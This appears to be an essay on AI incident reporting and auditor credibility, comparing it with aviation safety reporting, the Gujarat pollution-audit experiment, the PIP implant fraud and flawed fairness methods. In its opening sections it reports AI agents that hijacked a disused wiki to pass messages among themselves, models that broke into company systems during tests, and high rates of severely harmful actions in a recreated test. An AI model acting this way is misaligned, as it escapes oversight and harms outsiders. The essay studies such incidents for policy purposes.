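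In a separate case, OpenAI filed a formal report with the Commission after its agents took over a disused German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Commission confirmed the filing but wouldn't give the date, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay.

None of these deadlines would have exposed Anthropic's incidents sooner, because they all run from when the company learns what happened. The fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and Anthropic could find it only because it still had the records. If it had deleted them after six months, the minimum retention period for high-risk systems, the incident might never have been discovered. A duty to search test records regularly would have helped much more than a shorter deadline.

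### What incident counts can show

An incident count includes only the incidents that someone found and reported. Suppose a company has 40 incidents in one year and detects 10% of them, so it reports four. The next year it improves its models and its monitoring, has 20 incidents and detects half. It now reports ten, so it looks worse although it has become safer.

A count also needs a denominator, meaning the number of times an incident could have happened. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. Adding the fourth brought the total to seven runs among 481 million records, or about one in 69 million. Neither rate measures how likely a model is to attack an outsider when it has the opportunity. When Anthropic recreated a misconfigured test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about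 30% of the time. These last figures are the most relevant to someone planning another hacking test, although a model may behave differently in a simulation.

Comparing companies is even harder. In July, KQED warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others didn't mean they had avoided incidents, and Meta later disclosed one. California's first annual summary could have the same problem, listing no critical safety incidents even though models broke into several companies' systems during the period it covers.

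Incident counts are more useful if the definition of an incident and the effort to find incidents stay the same, and if companies report how much they searched. Individual reports can be valuable even without a reliable count; for example, Anthropic started looking for incidents because of one report from OpenAI.

### Lessons from aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding their clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

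The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, set up in 1976, spreads such warnings across the industry. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. People who break a rule by accident and report it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless there was a crash or a crime. NASA warns that the number of reports doesn't show how common a problem is. Officials measure accident rates using compulsory accident reports and the number of flights or hours flown.

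SB 53 lacks several of these features. It leaves out most near misses, exempts the reports from public-records law and provides for only a yearly public summary. If OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in only to the state, Anthropic might not have started its review two days later. A regulator could fix this by sending other developers a short technical warning within days.

Copying aviation's anonymity would be much harder. Thousands of pilots could have made a particular mistake, but only a few companies build the most capable models, so other developers could often guess which company a report was about. A detailed public report could also help attackers. Pilots can report their own mistakes directly to NASA, but AI incidents usually reach the authorities through a company that has a reputation to protect.

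Aviation also has the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after a crash even if the airline doesn't cooperate. METR and Redwood Research studied the Hugging Face break-in on terms set by OpenAI. They could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. When no investigator has legal powers, the company involved can decide what the investigation leaves out.

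## What makes assessors and their methods credible

Most assessors of AI depend on the company they assess for access, and many also for their fees. This may make them lenient, but leniency is hard to prove because outsiders rarely have a second measurement to compare with the assessor's. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat obtained one.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly environmental audit. Under the old system, the factory chose and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in air emissions and wastewater. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

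The old system had many formal safeguards. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, a firm could keep the same client for at most three consecutive years, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and a proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

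The experiment covered 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
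- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

An auditor who invented results on ten visits would have had about an 89% chance of a re-check on at least one of them.

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also re-checked some of the factories that were still under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the re-checks were above it. The false readings tended to be just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

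| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new system. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one, so it is unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors.

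Six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. The size of this effect is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of it. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

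The share of readings within the limit rose by only about three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution, probably because they had the most to fear from the regulator. It threatened to close factories or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was only slightly above.

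Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of the new system contributed, because they introduced the parts as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but they didn't randomise its timing. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, auditors could take a higher fee without doing better work if nobody checked it.

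### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest is much the same in AI, where vendors of hiring software in New York, EU providers and the companies in the White House Accord can usually choose their own assessors. Gujarat certified its auditors, limited repeat work and could strike auditors off, but they still falsified more than a quarter of their readings, so AI regulators shouldn't expect those safeguards to be enough.

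Re-checking works for AI assessments only where a second person can repeat the measurement. New York's impact ratio suits this well, since two auditors with the same records should get the same number. The state comptroller's review was a kind of re-check, and found many potential violations that the city had missed. A benchmark run is also repeatable if the evaluator has kept the exact model and settings.

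A conclusion such as "the risk of sabotage is very low" is much harder to re-check. If a second team disagreed, nobody could measure the risk directly to find out who was right. A bonus for matching the second team would then reward auditors for guessing what other experts think, which could make the field more confident without making it more accurate.

One partial substitute is to have two teams judge the same evidence separately and publish their disagreements. Duflo and colleagues mention another, a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which whoever hires the monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. This could work better for AI than for factories. A regulator could give auditors a model deliberately trained to hide a dangerous ability and record how many teams found it. But the result would only show how well auditors find planted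 faults, and real ones may be harder to spot.

Random assignment needs a reasonable number of qualified auditors. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second. Only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier developer, and they may need months to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they have to learn a client's affairs. Random assignment would be much easier to introduce for hiring software and other common high-risk systems, where there are many clients and the work is more routine.

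Two other limits on the experiment matter for AI. About 30% of the factories filed no audit in a given year under either system, so better auditing did not bring in the companies that stayed out. The factories that cleaned up also faced a regulator that could cut off their electricity. A voluntary audit of an AI company carries no such penalty, so it might become more honest without making the company safer.

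### The PIP breast implants

Gujarat's auditors often had good reason to know that their reports were false. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, deceived its assessor.

PIP sold implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. It filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its paperwork. PIP's notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, had certified the company's quality system. TÜV visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and PIP hid the industrial silicone from it. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, and a court later convicted PIP's founder.

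During those years, TÜV never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was using the wrong silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that the rules at the time did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. They had to act only if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Newer EU rules on medical devices require a surprise audit at least every five years, with tests on a sample of the products.

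An AI company could deceive an assessor in a similar way, by presenting one model for assessment and selling another, or by leaving a dangerous internal model out of its records. Computing records could serve the same purpose as PIP's invoices, because they are hard to reconcile with a company's claim that a training run never happened. The EU AI Act makes access to the trained model a last resort for notified bodies, so they will start with the paperwork, where a dishonest company would put most of its effort.

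### Paying and supervising the auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that audits can turn into rubber-stamping when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they examine. It lists other possible sources of funding, including insurers, a pool run by a regulator, an industry levy and business customers in high-stakes fields. It recommends none of them yet because there is so little evidence of how they would perform, but it calls for progress on the problem by the end of 2026.

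A pool run by a regulator is the closest to what worked in Gujarat, provided the regulator also chooses the auditor. The same condition applies to a levy, because if an industry body collected the money but let each company pick its own auditor, auditors would have almost as much incentive to be lenient.

Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate findings, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But this reason applies only to losses they cover, and some insurers have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks. An insurer also has little reason to worry about a disaster large enough to bankrupt it.

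Some indirect evidence supports letting customers pay for audits. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more where the first agency seemed to have more business at stake. AI customers would have to share the cost, though, or each would wait for another to buy the audit.

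Accreditation can keep out people who don't know how to test a model, but neither the Gujarat case nor the TÜV case suggests that it makes auditors honest or suspicious enough. The auditors in Gujarat were certified, and TÜV was an officially designated body.

An overseer could examine auditors' work directly. The American model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It inspects audits of listed companies and can penalise the auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar non-profit for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. This is one of the more promising proposals because such a body could carry out re-checks like those in Gujarat. Its main difficulty would be finding staff. The paper estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time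 on testing the safety of frontier AI, so the overseer's staff would often be judging former colleagues.

The shortage also makes the usual independence rules harder to apply. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees may count as a threat to the auditor's independence. An auditor that specialises in frontier AI has so few potential clients that it might struggle to stay below such a limit. Many experts also own shares in AI companies. The paper proposes barring lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but letting other team members take part if they disclose their holdings. It also suggests that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that research on financial audits has found to improve results.

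Liability would give auditors a reason to look harder, because they would have to pay for what they negligently missed. Courts have disagreed about how far this liability should extend. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim against TÜV in 2017, whereas a French appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. A large certification firm can insure against such claims, but a non-profit with 20 employees might have to stop auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice. That seems a sensible compromise, but it first requires some agreement on what best practice in AI auditing is.

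### Faulty methods in official tools

An honest and well-paid auditor can still use a bad method. In *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, examined 18 AI governance tools from governments and international organisations. It found that seven of them (39%) mentioned, recommended or included at least one of three methods that researchers consider unsuitable for the purpose. The three are the four-fifths rule and two techniques for explaining a model's decisions, SHAP and LIME.

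"Mentioned" covers some very minor cases. Chile's standard terms for buying AI mentioned LIME only as a method that could be used. The US Government Accountability Office named AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance to consider, and the review counted this because one of the package's many functions draws on the four-fifths rule. Singapore's AI Verify, by contrast, includes SHAP in its software. The review counted the OECD's catalogue as a single tool, although 15 of its entries involved a problematic method. So the 39% doesn't mean that 39% of the tools gave wrong answers.

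US officials meant the four-fifths rule, an 80% threshold, as a warning sign in American hiring. Programmers have since built it into general fairness software, which people use in other countries and for decisions other than hiring. The original guidelines say that a smaller gap can sometimes be discriminatory and a larger one lawful. Software that treats 80% as a pass mark leaves no room for that judgement, and some packages go further and adjust the data to "remove" the disparity.

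The rule can also miss discrimination completely if the audit tool compares the wrong groups. Suppose 50 people from each of four groups apply, and the hiring software selects 40 Black men, 10 Black women, 10 white men and 40 white women. The selection rate is 50% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, so the ratios by sex and by race are both 1.00. But Black women are selected at only a quarter of the rate of Black men. A tool that checks sex and race separately would miss this, but New York's audit would catch it because it covers combinations of the two.

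**SHAP** divides the credit for a model's output among its inputs. It uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 for sharing a team's winnings. In principle, it adds the inputs one at a time, measures how much each one changes the output, and averages these changes over every possible order.

Suppose the CV screener gives an average applicant 50 points and a young applicant 70, and the extra 20 points are entirely due to age. If age is the only relevant input, SHAP attributes all 20 points to it. But suppose the software also uses graduation year and years of experience, and any one of the three is enough to add the full 20 points. SHAP averages each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs can be added. Whichever of the three is added first is credited with all 20 points, and each is first in a third of the orders, so each averages about 6.7 points. An employer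 looking for age discrimination would see three modest influences instead of one large one.

The arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends on which inputs the analyst treats as separate. Kaye and Dixon also cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools couldn't accurately describe what the scores meant. Some trusted the tools anyway because they were popular.

To explain one decision, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs them through the model and fits a linear formula to the results. The alterations are random, so a second run on the same case can give a different explanation.

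A straight line can also describe the model poorly. Suppose the CV screener gives its highest scores to applicants with about six years of experience and lower scores to anyone with much more or much less. For someone with exactly six years, the score falls in both directions, so the best straight line is nearly flat. LIME's explanation would give experience almost no weight, even though the software would have rejected the same person with one year or fifteen.

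Both techniques can still help developers look for faults in a model if they treat the output as a clue. The output is much weaker evidence of why the software rejected a particular applicant, especially since researchers have shown that a company can manipulate LIME's explanations. For high-stakes decisions, some researchers recommend models simple enough for people to follow directly.

The World Privacy Forum finished its research in October 2023, so the review doesn't cover any corrections publishers made to their tools later. The OECD may have removed some of the 15 entries from its catalogue because they weren't updated, but a vendor can update an entry without fixing the method. Anyone who uses one of the seven tools today should check whether the current version still uses these methods.

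### How many tools anyone has tested

A method with no known faults may still be untested. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) collects 226 tools for responsible AI from the research literature, including checklists, software and documentation templates. Only 82 of them (36%) came with any evidence that their makers had checked whether the tools were usable or effective.

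Even that figure overstates validation, because hypothetical case studies counted. The widely used Model Cards template qualified with two of them. Later research found that the template's emphasis on accuracy could lead people to overlook other harms.

The study's examples of validated tools include AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas, which Kaye and Dixon criticise for relying on the four-fifths rule. The two reviews are compatible because a developer can show that a fairness package runs correctly and is easy to use without showing that the rule's 80% threshold is suitable for a bank in Singapore.

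The 36% could also be wrong in the other direction, because Kuehnert and colleagues looked for evidence in each tool's own documentation and could have missed tests that outsiders carried out later. They also left out tools meant for governments. Two of the researchers separately labelled a subset of the tools to check that they agreed, but the paper gives agreement scores only for the labels on users and stages of development, not for the judgement about validation.

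Of the 82 validated tools, 78% were for developers and fewer than 10% for the communities that AI affects. Someone rejected by hiring software therefore has very few tested tools for challenging the decision.

A government with many similar agencies could run a much stronger test, modelled on the Gujarat experiment. It could randomly choose which agencies start using a new impact assessment first, then compare complaints, reversed decisions and harm to the public between the two groups. It would need to look for mistakes equally hard in both groups, or the agencies with the better procedure might appear to make more of them.

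### A checklist for judging an assessment

Of the eight items below, only independence and repeat checks are supported by a randomised experiment, which tested them together and in another industry. Several of the others rest on individual cases or on argument alone.

| Item | What to ask | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid measure | Does the test measure the property in the claim, for this use? | Reviews: Kaye and Dixon found official tools using methods out of context, and Kuehnert and colleagues found that most tools had no reported validation |
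| Adequate access | Could the assessor examine the product and the underlying records, without warning if necessary? | Cases: PIP deceived an assessor that came by appointment and didn't test the implants |
| Independence | Who chooses the assessor, pays it and can replace it? | Experiment: false reports fell by about 80% in Gujarat under the whole package |
| Competence | Has the assessor shown that it can find this kind of fault? | Mostly argument, though the survey of SHAP users shows that experts can misread their own tools |
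| Repeatability | Would a second team get the same result, and has anyone checked? | Experiment: re-checks were part of the Gujarat package. LIME's changing explanations show the problem in AI |
| Stated uncertainty | How different could the true result be? | Statistics: a small sample can't settle a close result. The claim that readers make better decisions when they see the range is an argument |
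| Expiry date | Which changes would make the finding out of date? | Argument: *Frontier AI Auditing* wants findings to lapse when their assumptions stop holding |
| Openness to challenge | Can outsiders see enough to dispute the finding, and does anyone have to respond? | Cases: the comptroller found violations the city had missed, and METR's objections led Anthropic to revise a report |
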